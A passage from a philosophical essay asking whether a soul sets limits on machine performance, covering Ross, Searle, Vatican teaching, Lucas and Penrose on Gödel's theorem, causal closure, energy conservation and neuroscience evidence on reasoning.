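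### What Ross's argument implies for performance

Even if Ross is right, his argument can't be used to predict that a machine will get a sum wrong. Step 2 requires a rival function that fits every answer the machine ever gives, so the difference between that function and addition cannot show up in any of those answers.

Ross accepts this. He writes that a machine reliably gets the results people get, "perhaps even more reliably than we do", but that it adds "the way puppets walk". So he allows, at least for arithmetic, that a machine can match human performance by other means, which premise 3 denies.

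He also compares the machine to a flight simulator, which gives a pilot real training without flying. The comparison helps because a simulation's value depends on what someone wants from it. A simulated flight to Rome doesn't take passengers there. Simulated addition is more like the training, since an accountant who copies the calculator's 125 into her books has the right total.

In a footnote, Ross comes closer to a claim about performance. He argues that if thoughts were brain states, infinitely many theorems would be beyond human understanding, because a brain has only finitely many states. He believes people can understand any theorem, leaving aside "accidents" such as how intelligent they are and how the theorem is presented to them. But every person we can observe has these limits. Nobody will understand a theorem that takes longer than a lifetime to read, so the unlimited capacity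 Ross describes would never give a person an observable advantage over a machine.

Searle's Chinese room is a similar, secular argument. The man in the room runs a program by following a rulebook, yet he understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook, so that the whole system was inside him, and still understand no Chinese. Searle thought that brains cause understanding through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, and he did not believe in a soul. He and Ross disagree about what a program lacks, but not about how good its answers can be.

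### The Vatican and Pope Leo

The Catholic Church teaches that intellect and will are spiritual powers, but it has mostly not set a limit on what machines can do. In paragraph 9 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican grants that AI can "augment or even supersede" human abilities in many fields. It reports that many researchers hope to build a single system that can perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and it does not call this impossible.

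In paragraphs 10 to 12, the Vatican document rejects the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing for people and machines. Turing's test measures only whether a machine's responses are appropriate, however the machine produces them. The Vatican concludes that AI has sophisticated abilities "to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

Paragraphs 30 to 32 are harder to interpret. In paragraph 31, the Vatican describes AI as confined to "a logical-mathematical framework, which imposes inherent limitations", and contrasts it with human intelligence, which grows through bodily experience. This sounds like a limit in principle. But in paragraph 32, the Vatican says AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment or the ability to establish authentic relationships", and the word "currently" suggests that a later system might.

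The two passages are consistent if the inherent limits apply to understanding and "currently" applies to how well machines imitate it, but the Vatican does not say it means this. Its reasons also do not establish a limit on the results machines can achieve. Engineers can give an AI system a body by putting it in a robot, and a program that only follows mathematical rules can still write a condolence letter.

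The Vatican also has its own reason not to base human dignity on performance. In paragraph 34, it warns against valuing people by the work they can do and says that an unconscious person or a suffering old person keeps their full dignity. If human worth depended on doing things that machines cannot, many people would already lack it.

In a 2025 Commonweal article, Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University largely agrees with the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* but doubts its claim that AI cannot replicate authentic empathy, only simulate empathetic responses. He thinks this "seems true now" but is far from certain that it will stay true. His doubt is reasonable if it concerns behaviour, since machines are getting better at responding to people's emotions. But if authentic empathy must include feeling, better behaviour could not show that the Vatican was wrong.

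Pope Leo draws a similar line in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which the Vatican released on 25 May 2026 (Axios, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity*, 2026). In paragraphs 98 and 99, he warns that statements about AI date quickly and denies that AI understands or feels anything, but he grants that it often surpasses people in speed and computation. He adds that even the designers of current systems only partly understand how they work, because the systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'".

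In *§99 of Magnifica Humanitas and the Failure of Moral Imagination*, Kravcenko asks how Pope Leo can be certain that AI systems have no experiences when even their designers do not fully understand them. He cites Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who said at the presentation of the encyclical that researchers had found internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he did not know what this meant. Kravcenko also finds it odd that Leo, in paragraph 111, describes innovation as a way of taking part in the divine act of creation if what people create is inert.

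The charge of inconsistency seems weak. People grew crystals long before they understood how crystals form, and their ignorance was no reason to suspect that crystals had feelings. A human work can also share in God's creativity without being alive, as a cathedral might. Kravcenko makes a stronger point when he says that Leo's confidence rests on the philosophical view that a mind needs a living body. Many philosophers reject that view, and Leo's denial gives them little reason to change their minds.

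Olah's findings are also relevant to performance. Kravcenko reports that Anthropic's researchers found 171 representations of emotions in one model and that these influenced what it wrote. A machine might therefore have the part of an emotion that guides behaviour, whether or not it feels anything.

A Catholic can defend Leo's certainty from doctrine. Michael Augros's *AI Has No Soul*, published in the National Catholic Register before the encyclical, argues from the Catechism that intellect and will belong to a spiritual soul and that God creates each one directly, so no developer can make one. Whether God might give a soul to a machine is a separate question. This is a good argument for someone who accepts the Catechism, and Augros is careful about what it implies. He writes that no AI system will ever think "however successfully it may produce practical results". He compares AI to a thermostat,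 which turns on the heating without any awareness of the cold.

In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt supports Leo's conclusion about human dignity without relying on theology. He argues that people matter to one another in ways unrelated to cognitive ability. For example, they give each other names instead of numbers and treat even dead bodies with solemnity. Augros's and Harcourt's positions are both compatible with machines doing every job.

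### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AI has human-level intelligence, and that "the evidence is clear". (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments.) The philosopher Edward Feser, who defended Ross's argument in 2013, replied in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026).

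Chen and his colleagues define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. It must cover many domains and do well in them, but it need not work as a human brain does. Feser objects that this definition cannot distinguish intelligence from a good imitation, just as defining gold as a yellowish metal would not distinguish it from pyrite. In his view, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or science follows from this capacity but is distinct from it.

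Much of the disagreement is therefore about the meaning of "intelligence". If the word means what Chen and his colleagues say it means, researchers can settle the question by testing machines on enough tasks. Feser says little against their claim in this sense. He does make the factual claim that AI programs can often be "tripped up" in ways that show a lack of understanding. But he adds that more data or better algorithms might fix such errors, and he names no task that machines will never be able to do.

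Even if both sides agreed to use Feser's definition, they would still disagree about whether a machine can have concepts. Feser says it cannot, because computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols and never to their meaning. Chen and his colleagues could reply that a system has a concept if it uses that concept correctly in enough different situations, whatever the system is made of. Higher test scores would not resolve this disagreement.

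Feser compares AI to stage magic. He says that however good Penn and Teller's illusions become, they will never be real magic, because sleight of hand is the wrong sort of method. The analogy works for understanding, but it would mislead if applied to performance. A magician who seems to saw an assistant in half and restore her has not healed anyone. But if a machine writes a proof without understanding it, the proof can still be valid, and mathematicians can build on it.

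The claim in *Nature* is also modest for forecasting purposes, because "almost all cognitive tasks" leaves out some cognitive tasks and all physical ones. Chen and his colleagues could be right about human-level intelligence even if machines were still decades away from matching humans at every task.

### Tasks that count only if a person does them

Augros says that AI can imitate a counsellor, friend, scientist, artist, judge or teacher, but cannot truly be one. How much the imitation leaves out depends on the role. If an imitation scientist finds a drug that works, patients still recover, but an imitation friend may leave out what the other person wanted most.

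It helps to ask whether a task would still count as done if nobody knew who or what had done it. A working drug from an unknown source is still a working drug. For some other tasks, it matters a great deal who did them:

- **Absolution.** In Catholic teaching, only a priest can absolve a penitent. A machine could say the right words, and they would not count. But they would not count from a layperson either, and a layperson has a soul, so having a soul is not enough. Catholics believe that absolution has a real effect, the forgiveness of sins. No observer can detect that effect, so it lies outside performance as defined here.
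- **Friendship.** The Vatican says that authentic relationships require being with other people in their pain and their joy, and that AI can only simulate this. A machine could still do many of the things that friends do, such as listening, giving advice and remembering a birthday.
- **Bearing responsibility.** The Vatican holds that only a human being is truly a moral agent, and that ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI must rest with people. On this view, a machine might operate better than any surgeon and still be unable to answer for the operation. Legal responsibility is more flexible. Courts hold companies liable for harm, and a company has no soul of its own.

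Harcourt mentions a half marathon in Beijing that a robot "won". Even if a robot covers the distance faster than any human, it has not won a race that is open only to humans. This would be true even if nobody had a soul. Tasks that are reserved for people by definition therefore don't support the argument from the soul, because the limit comes from the description of the task.

If forecasts about "every task" included such tasks, the right answer would be "never", and a forecaster could give it without knowing anything about machines. The usual survey questions about HLMI and full automation of labour avoid this by excluding any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

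This makes the forecasts more informative about what machines will be able to do and less informative about which jobs will remain. Someone who expects machines to perform surgery as well as the best surgeons by 2040 might also expect hospitals to keep employing surgeons, because patients want a person to be accountable for what happens to them.

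## Does Gödel's theorem show that human minds exceed every machine?

Ross's argument gives no reason to expect a wrong answer from a machine. But the philosopher John Lucas, whom Menuge follows on infinite loops, and the physicist Roger Penrose claim that every machine will fail to produce some truth of arithmetic that a person can recognise. They base this claim on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If they are right, premise 3 has support from mathematics and does not depend on which tasks machines have failed so far.

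### The theorem

A formal system consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A program can check every proof in such a system. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms concern the addition and multiplication of whole numbers.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Under the ordinary rules of logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement. If it proves both P and not-P, it can derive "P or 2 + 2 = 5" from P, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. It can then use not-P to rule out P, which leaves 2 + 2 = 5.

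Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. He showed how to construct such a statement:

1. **Turn formulas into numbers.** Give each symbol a number and combine the numbers using primes. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, then "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way.
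2. **Turn provability into arithmetic.** A program can check proofs, so "*x* is the number of a proof of formula number *y*" describes a relation between numbers, and the system can express it using addition and multiplication.
3. **Make a formula refer to itself.** Take the formula "putting the number *x* in place of the variable in formula number *x* gives a sentence with no proof". This formula has a number too, say *n*. Now put *n* in place of *x*, and call the resulting sentence G. It amounts to "putting *n* in place of the variable in formula number *n* gives a sentence with no proof". But the sentence you get by doing that is G itself. So G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

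Suppose the system proved G. That proof would have a number, and by checking it the system could also prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. The system would then be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves G, so G is true.

The system can carry out this reasoning itself and prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could derive G, which a consistent system cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and it is the main problem for Lucas's argument.

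### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, addresses anyone who claims that a particular machine is equivalent to his mind. His argument has five steps:

1. The machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and a finite number of initial assumptions. Someone could write these down as rules and axioms. The result is a formal system that proves exactly the arithmetical statements the machine can produce as true. (Lucas lets the machine make random choices, as long as it chooses among permitted steps.)
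2. To be equivalent to a mind, the machine must be consistent and able to do simple arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, there is then a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
5. He can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so it is not equivalent to his mind.

Lucas's opponent might add G to the machine as a new axiom, but this creates a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The opponent might then add a rule that generates an infinite sequence of Gödel sentences, but the rule becomes part of the machine, so the improved machine has another Gödel sentence that is not in the sequence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must name one definite machine, and Lucas then finds its weak point.

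Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950, saying that a person who wins this way beats only one machine at a time, since another machine can supply the missing answer. Lucas considers this irrelevant because a model of his mind has to be a single machine, and he claims only to differ from each machine, not to be superior to all of them. He admits that the question the machine fails on is "niggling".

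Lucas is right that one small difference would show that his mind is not a given machine. But premise 3 needs a task that no machine can do, and a machine can produce any particular G immediately if G is among its axioms. The task would have to be more general, such as deciding for any machine whether its Gödel sentence is true, and it is doubtful that people can do this.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

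The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the best-known objection with Lucas in conversation, before the article appeared. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To outdo the machine, Lucas has to know that the system is consistent.

He may have good evidence that a familiar system is consistent. In his talk *The Gödelian Argument*, Lucas (2003) points out that Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using principles from outside it. But a machine given Gentzen's principles can reproduce his proof. People also have a mixed record at judging consistency. In 1902, Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege about a contradiction in the logical system Frege had built as a foundation for arithmetic. In a note to his talk, Lucas quotes the logician Martin Davis, who names Frege and four other great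 logicians who proposed serious systems that later turned out to be inconsistent.

Judging *every* system is far harder. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can show this, so Peano arithmetic contradicts the new axiom and the system is inconsistent. If it is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. As with endless loops, anyone who could always recognise a consistent system could therefore settle the hypothesis.

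Lucas (2003) answers in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a 1990 lecture, that the burden is on his opponent. He suggests asking the opponent whether the proposed machine would ever affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent and no model of a mind. If it wouldn't, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and Lucas can conclude that its Gödel sentence is true.

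This reasoning is valid, but it relies on someone else's knowledge of everything the machine will ever produce, and a machine could use such knowledge too. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that a system can, without contradiction, learn from an outside source that it is consistent and conclude that its Gödel sentence is true. The theorem limits only what the system can derive from its own resources.

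The opponent may also not know the answer to Lucas's question, in which case Lucas says the opponent has not done his homework. But a claim can be true even if nobody can supply the details. For example, the number of grains of sand on a beach is either odd or even, though nobody will ever find out which.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises a related objection that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf made in 1967. He argued that the system that describes a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could work out its Gödel sentence. People could then be machines without being able to tell which machines they are.

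Lucas replies that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might help him write the sentence down, but he would still need to know whether it was true. Chalmers points out that a program with human reasoning powers might be a simulation of a whole brain. Some formal system would produce the same outputs, but its rules might be about as complex as the simulation, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they ever lead to a contradiction.

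### Inconsistent and fallible minds

Some critics accept that a machine equivalent to a human would be inconsistent, because humans are. Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems, so Lucas could not use it against such a machine. Lucas replies that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

That is true only of a machine that draws every logical consequence of what it accepts. A database with two different birthdays for one customer contains a contradiction, but it will not report that 2 + 2 = 5. Lucas considers a machine that handles contradictions by following a special rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He objects that it would be irrational to accept a form of argument in one case and refuse it in another. This may be a fair criticism of how the machine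 reasons, but it doesn't show that people's output is any better. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and nobody showed that it was faulty until 1890.

Lucas prefers to call people fallible, and he claims that a fallible machine which corrects itself would still be subject to the theorem. This seems to be wrong, as a simple program shows. The program immediately accepts every statement of the form "no whole number has property P", where P is a property that a computer can check for any number. It then checks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and withdraws the statement if it finds a counterexample.

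A system's Gödel sentence, G, has this form, since it amounts to "no whole number is the number of a proof of G". If the system is consistent, the program will accept G and never withdraw it. If the system is inconsistent, the program will eventually find a proof of G and change its answer. Its final answer is right in both cases. The theorem doesn't prevent this because it applies only to sets of statements that some program can list. A program can list everything this one ever accepts, including its mistakes, but no program can list exactly the answers that this one will never withdraw.

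The program is still poor at mathematics, because it can never determine that an answer is final, whereas a person with a proof can stop checking. But it shows that "the machine cannot produce G" is a claim about machines that never retract an answer, and human mathematicians sometimes retract theirs too.

### A sentence that Lucas cannot assert

In a reply, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), the philosopher C. Whiteley compared Lucas's argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence of his own: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, the sentence is true, and anyone else can assert it without difficulty.

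By the standard Lucas applies to machines, other people therefore have an ability that he lacks, yet nobody would conclude that his mind is weaker than theirs. He has trouble with the sentence only because it is about him, and a machine's failure to prove its own Gödel sentence might be no more significant.

Lucas might reply that Whiteley's sentence is defective. He dismisses "This statement is untrue" on the grounds that nobody can tell what it claims, whereas a Gödel sentence is a definite statement about numbers. However, Chalmers uses Gödel's method to construct a sentence, here called L, that is equivalent to "I do not believe L". He assumes that the person reasoning can do arithmetic, reason by *modus ponens* and keep track of her own beliefs. Now suppose that she is also certain of her own consistency:

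1. If she believed L, she would also believe that she believed it.
2. But L is equivalent to "I do not believe L", so she would then have contradictory beliefs.
3. She can work this out. Since she is certain that she is consistent, she concludes that she does not believe L.
4. That conclusion is equivalent to L, so she now believes L, and she is inconsistent after all.

This proof does not assume that she is a machine, so a person with a soul who was certain that her reasoning is sound would reach the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that people cannot know "unassailably" that their reasoning is sound.

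Lucas could take a more modest position. He says that a person can know something on good grounds while admitting she might conceivably be wrong, and that people know they are consistent in this way. This kind of knowledge avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines, because a machine could also report that it is very probably consistent, as long as it did not treat the report as a proof.

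### Penrose's new argument

Penrose's first version, published in 1989, was similar to Lucas's but used Turing's theorem about programs that run forever. He applied it to the whole community of mathematicians and concluded that they do not use a "knowably sound" procedure, meaning one that can be known to prove only truths. Critics can accept this conclusion and reply that mathematicians use a sound procedure but cannot know that it is sound.

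His 1994 book, *Shadows of the Mind*, contains a new argument designed to block this reply. Penrose (1996) expressed surprise that, of the nine commentators he was answering, only Chalmers had addressed it. In the new argument, a mathematician considers what would follow if she were some system F, meaning that F contained every method of proof open to humans:

1. Suppose that I am F. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
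2. Let F′ be F together with the extra assumption "I am F". That assumption is true if I am F, so F′ is sound too.
3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, and F′ contains both my methods and this assumption. So F′ *can* prove it.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning works for any other system.

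The new argument improves on Lucas's because the mathematician relies on trust in her own methods instead of having to examine F and judge whether it is consistent. Chalmers thinks the argument goes wrong by relying on this trust. His proof about L shows that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without the assumption "I am F", so Penrose cannot conclude from the contradiction that the assumption is false.

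Penrose replied that self-trust is safe if it covers only a restricted class of statements, such as statements that a particular computation never stops. L is outside this class, so the contradiction does not arise. This is a good answer to Chalmers's proof as it stands, but it leaves open whether Penrose's new argument works under such restrictions. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the new argument requires notions of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability. Such notions easily produce paradoxes. Koellner sets out a natural system for handling them, and Penrose's argument is invalid in that system.

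Stern shows in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of Penrose's argument. He does find a reasonable theory in which Penrose's overall strategy leads to a sound argument, but he considers that argument implausible.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. He gave his view in his 1951 Gibbs Lecture at Brown University, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about the whole-number solutions of equations that the human mind can never solve, or both.

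The mind here is idealised, with unlimited time and memory. Suppose a machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that this mind could ever prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a true mathematical statement that the machine never produces, so the mind cannot prove it. The mind cannot disprove it either, because it proves only truths. So if the mind is equivalent to a machine, there is a mathematical question that people can never answer.

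Anyone who infers from the theorem that the mind has no limits must therefore first rule out permanently unsolvable problems. Gödel said that if such problems existed and the mind were a machine, people would be unable to understand fully how their own minds work, and would mistake this inability for the mind's "boundlessness or inexhaustibility". We might expect a person in this position to feel, as Lucas did, that they can always go one step further than any machine.

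Lucas describes Gödel as a convinced dualist. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is permanently beyond human reason, but he did not think he had proved either belief. He hoped for a proof that the mind is not a machine once logicians had resolved the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth.

Gödel also thought that either possibility counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it seems to be more than the brain, which he took to be a finite machine. If some problems are unsolvable, he argued, then people did not create mathematics, because a creator knows everything about what he creates. The claim about creators is weak, since people invented chess without knowing whether White can always force a win. And even if mathematical objects exist independently of people, it doesn't follow that people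 have souls.

Koellner has made the assumptions behind this debate explicit. He grants the idealised mind a great deal: it knows every truth of elementary logic, accepts whatever follows by *modus ponens* from what it knows, knows only truths, and knows that it knows them. Together with standard principles of arithmetic and truth, these assumptions are enough to prove Gödel's either-or conclusion. They are not enough to prove that the mind surpasses every machine, as William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson showed by testing which claims are consistent with them:

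| Claim | Consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| Some machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised mind | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine has the same output as itself | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to have the same output as itself | No (Reinhardt) |

A mind could know that it was equivalent to some machine without knowing which one, just as a person can know before a raffle that some ticket will win without knowing which. When Lucas's opponent names a machine and guarantees that it is consistent, Lucas can show that it is not equivalent to his mind, but he cannot show this for a machine that nobody can identify or vouch for.

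These results don't show that the mind *is* a machine. In the system Koellner built to test Penrose's new argument, nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's conclusion.

### Minds that are neither machines nor souls

Even if Lucas or Penrose were right, humans might not have souls. Lucas calls himself a dualist about explanation because he thinks people's reasons for acting explain their behaviour in a different way from laws of nature, but he has difficulty with Descartes's substance dualism.

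In his 1961 article, Lucas allows that engineers might build something so complicated that it has a mind of its own. He would not call it a machine, because its behaviour would not follow from the workings of its parts. But whatever Lucas called it, if such an artefact could do everything people do, premise 3 would be false.

Penrose is a materialist who thinks present physics is incomplete. He proposes that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells, and that a future theory will show that no computer can simulate these processes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stanley Klein's objection that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects on nerve cells to be easy to find. Chalmers adds that it is no clearer why quantum processes should produce consciousness than why computation should.

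Gödel's theorem does not settle whether the brain's physics is computable, which is a question for science. If Penrose is right, ordinary computers will never match people at everything. But an engineer might still build a device that uses the same physics as the brain, so Penrose's theory doesn't set a limit on all machines.

### The limit that the theorem does set

Gödel's theorem shows that no machine that works as a consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic, however much time and memory it has. If human mathematicians work in the same way, the limit applies to them too.

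Gödel's theorem has little bearing on what real people can do, because they do not have unlimited time. A person could be asked only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, each short enough to read, so a machine like Block's Blockhead could in principle store a suitable reply for every possible sequence of them. When another critic pointed out that a person's actual output is finite and so a machine could reproduce it, Lucas replied that what matters is what the person could still go on to do. But the stored replies would cover every question that anyone could ask that person. Such a machine would be too large to build in practice.

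The theorem also does not prevent machines from doing most of what mathematicians do. It did not prevent them from producing the computer-checked proofs described earlier, because each is a proof in some formal system. A machine that took over a mathematician's work could not prove its own consistency from its own principles, but nobody has shown that the mathematician could prove their own consistency that way either.

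## Are human abilities the work of a finite brain that could be reproduced?

The first two premises of the argument from the soul are that humans have an immaterial soul and that it affects what they can do. Scientific evidence bears most directly on the second. Everything we can observe a person do, including speaking and writing, involves bodily movement. So if the soul helps a student write a proof, it must at some point make the matter in her body move differently than it otherwise would have.

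### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643, Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to ask Descartes how a soul that is "only a thinking substance" could affect the bodily spirits, the fine fluid that he thought flowed through the nerves to the muscles. The University of Notre Dame's *Elisabeth on dualism* (2018) explains that she agreed with him that minds affect bodies, since people act on their desires and intentions, but she could not see how minds could do so.

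Descartes compared the soul to weight, which people thought moved a stone without pushing against its surface. Elisabeth answered that she would find it easier to believe the soul is material.

A dualist who can't answer her question might still be right, because explanations in physics also stop somewhere. A physicist can say how strongly two electrons repel each other, but may have no deeper account of why charged things repel at all. A dualist could likewise say that souls affecting brains is a basic fact. Later objections are more serious because they suggest that physical causes already account for everything the body does.

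### Causal closure

Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough by itself to bring the event about. Applied to the student, the argument runs:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The movements of the student's hand are physical events, and they have causes.
3. So they have sufficient physical causes, such as activity in her nerves and muscles.
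4. Movements like these do not regularly have two separate causes, each of which is enough by itself.
5. So nothing immaterial causes her hand to move.

Quantum physics complicates step 1, because some events seem to happen partly by chance. But a defender of the argument can say that physical causes fix the probabilities of these events, so an immaterial soul can't change them.

A dualist could reject step 4 and say that the soul and the brain are each a sufficient cause, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it. The soul would then have a causal role, but this doesn't help the argument about machines, because if the brain was enough, the student would have written the same proof without a soul.

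Dualists who think the soul changes what the body does have to reject step 1. Swinburne (2019) argues that belief in causal closure is self-defeating. His argument is roughly that evidence for any theory reaches us through what people observe, remember and report, and it is good evidence only if their experiences caused their reports. If closure is true and experiences are not physical, no experience has ever caused a report. A physicalist can accept this and reply that experiences are things the brain does, so they cause reports in the ordinary way. The argument is still a problem for epiphenomenalists, who accept closure but think experience is non-physical.

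### The conservation of energy

One traditional reason to believe in closure is that physics seems to forbid interference from outside. According to this argument, if immaterial minds acted on brains, energy would not be conserved in brains. But conservation of energy is a law of physics, so immaterial minds do not act on brains. Leibniz raised this objection against Descartes's followers, and philosophers still use it. *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (Cucu and Pitts, 2019) reconstructs the argument and rejects it.

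Conservation of energy means that the energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows across the region's boundary. The amount in the brain can vary, because blood carries energy in and heat carries it out. But if a soul set off a nerve impulse, the brain would gain a little energy that had not come from anywhere.

Some dualists answer that the soul only moves existing energy around. Cucu and Pitts think this fails, and they defend the bolder reply that conservation holds except where a mind acts on matter. This reply fits the way physicists explain conservation, though it may sound like special pleading. In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a theorem that links conservation laws to symmetries. For energy, the relevant symmetry is that the laws governing a system stay the same over time.

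A ball thrown into the air shows the connection. If the ball has mass *m*, height *h* and upward speed *v*, and gravity has strength *g*, its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + *mgh*.

Gravity reduces the upward speed at the rate *g*. Allowing for the possibility that *g* itself changes, the energy changes at the rate

d*E*/d*t* = −*mvg* + *mgv* + *mh*(d*g*/d*t*) = *mh*(d*g*/d*t*).

If *g* is constant, the rate is zero and the ball's energy never changes. But if gravity varied from day to day, someone could use 90 joules to raise a one-kilogram ball ten metres when *g* was 9, then get 100 joules by dropping it when *g* was 10. Energy would not be conserved, because the law had changed between the two days.

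A soul that acts on the student's brain only when she decides to write would likewise make the equations that describe her brain change with time, and Noether's theorem would then give no reason to expect conservation there. The objection therefore assumes that nothing from outside acts on the brain, which is what it was supposed to prove. *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019) defends the same conclusion and stresses that conservation applies to each place separately, so a failure inside one brain would not affect physics on the Moon.

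This seems a good answer to attempts to refute dualism with textbook physics. But it commits the dualist to a physical effect that scientists could in principle look for. Cucu and Pitts say that a decent objection would have to come from studying the brain.

### Does known physics leave room for a soul?

Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, argues that such an effect is very unlikely, given what physicists know about the particles in brains. He relies on the Core Theory, which combines the standard theory of particles and forces with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. The theory doesn't cover dark matter or the Big Bang, but within its range it has an equation for how any collection of particles will change over time, apart from the chance in quantum measurements.

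Brains seem to fall well within this range. Experiments have confirmed the theory for collisions in which particles exchange up to 10¹¹ electronvolts of energy, while the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². Physicists would have to have overestimated the theory's range by a factor of more than a billion for brains to fall outside it. Carroll adds that any unknown force strong enough to affect nerve cells would already have shown up in experiments.

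He also doubts that the brain's complexity makes a difference. In the Core Theory, a particle responds only to what happens at its own location, so an electron follows the same equations in a brain as in a rock. A brain contains about 10²⁷ particles, but by the standards of particle physics they are spread so thinly that the brain is "practically empty space".

Carroll mainly argues against theories that give matter mental properties, and largely sets substance dualism aside. But his argument also counts against a soul that moves particles, because those particles would depart from the Core Theory's predictions. He concedes that his argument isn't a proof. Collider experiments examine a few particles at a time, so they can't rule out laws that apply only to very complex arrangements.

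The philosopher Philip Goff takes up this possibility in *Putting Consciousness First*. He suggests that the Core Theory might be a complete account of what particles do by themselves, while a whole brain has additional powers that act alongside theirs. If so, someone who knew the Core Theory perfectly would still wrongly predict where some of a brain's particles will be a moment later. Goff thinks it is an open question whether this happens, because neuroscientists know so little about how brain cells produce the brain's larger functions. For example, one pixel of a typical brain scan covers about 5.5 million neurons.

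The best answer to Carroll is probably that nobody has compared the particles in a living brain with the theory's predictions, and nobody could. But our ignorance about the brain is not evidence that it has new powers, and ordinary physics has done well where scientists could check it closely. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the electric currents across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre and used them to calculate that an impulse should travel along it at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2.

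Even if Goff's suggestion is right, it may not help a defender of the soul. He thinks consciousness is a basic feature of matter, and the new powers he describes would arise when matter is organised in the right way. An engineer who reproduced that organisation might get the same powers.

### Brain damage and reasoning

If the soul does the student's reasoning, we might naturally expect her reasoning to survive brain injuries, even if she has trouble expressing it. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning in 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain, mostly from tumours or strokes, and in 81 healthy people of similar age and education. For the main comparisons, they used the 176 patients whose damage was mainly in the frontal lobes (102) or further back (74).

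In one test of analogies, participants saw a set of coloured numbers and chose which of two other sets followed the same abstract rule. For example, a set in which the numbers increase might match one in which the colour becomes more intense. In a separate task, used to check perception, people only had to pick the set that looked most similar.

The other test had 24 questions about what follows from two statements. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, it follows that Ann is taller than Carol. If Ann is taller than Beth and Ann is taller than Carol, nothing follows about whether Beth is taller than Carol. Mole and colleagues call the second kind of question indeterminate.

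Patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people on both the analogies and deduction, and worse than patients with damage further back on the analogies. Patients with right-sided damage did worse than those with left-sided damage on the analogies and on the indeterminate questions, but not on questions with a definite answer. The researchers mapped the injuries and found that the same right frontal network also mattered for a standard test of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

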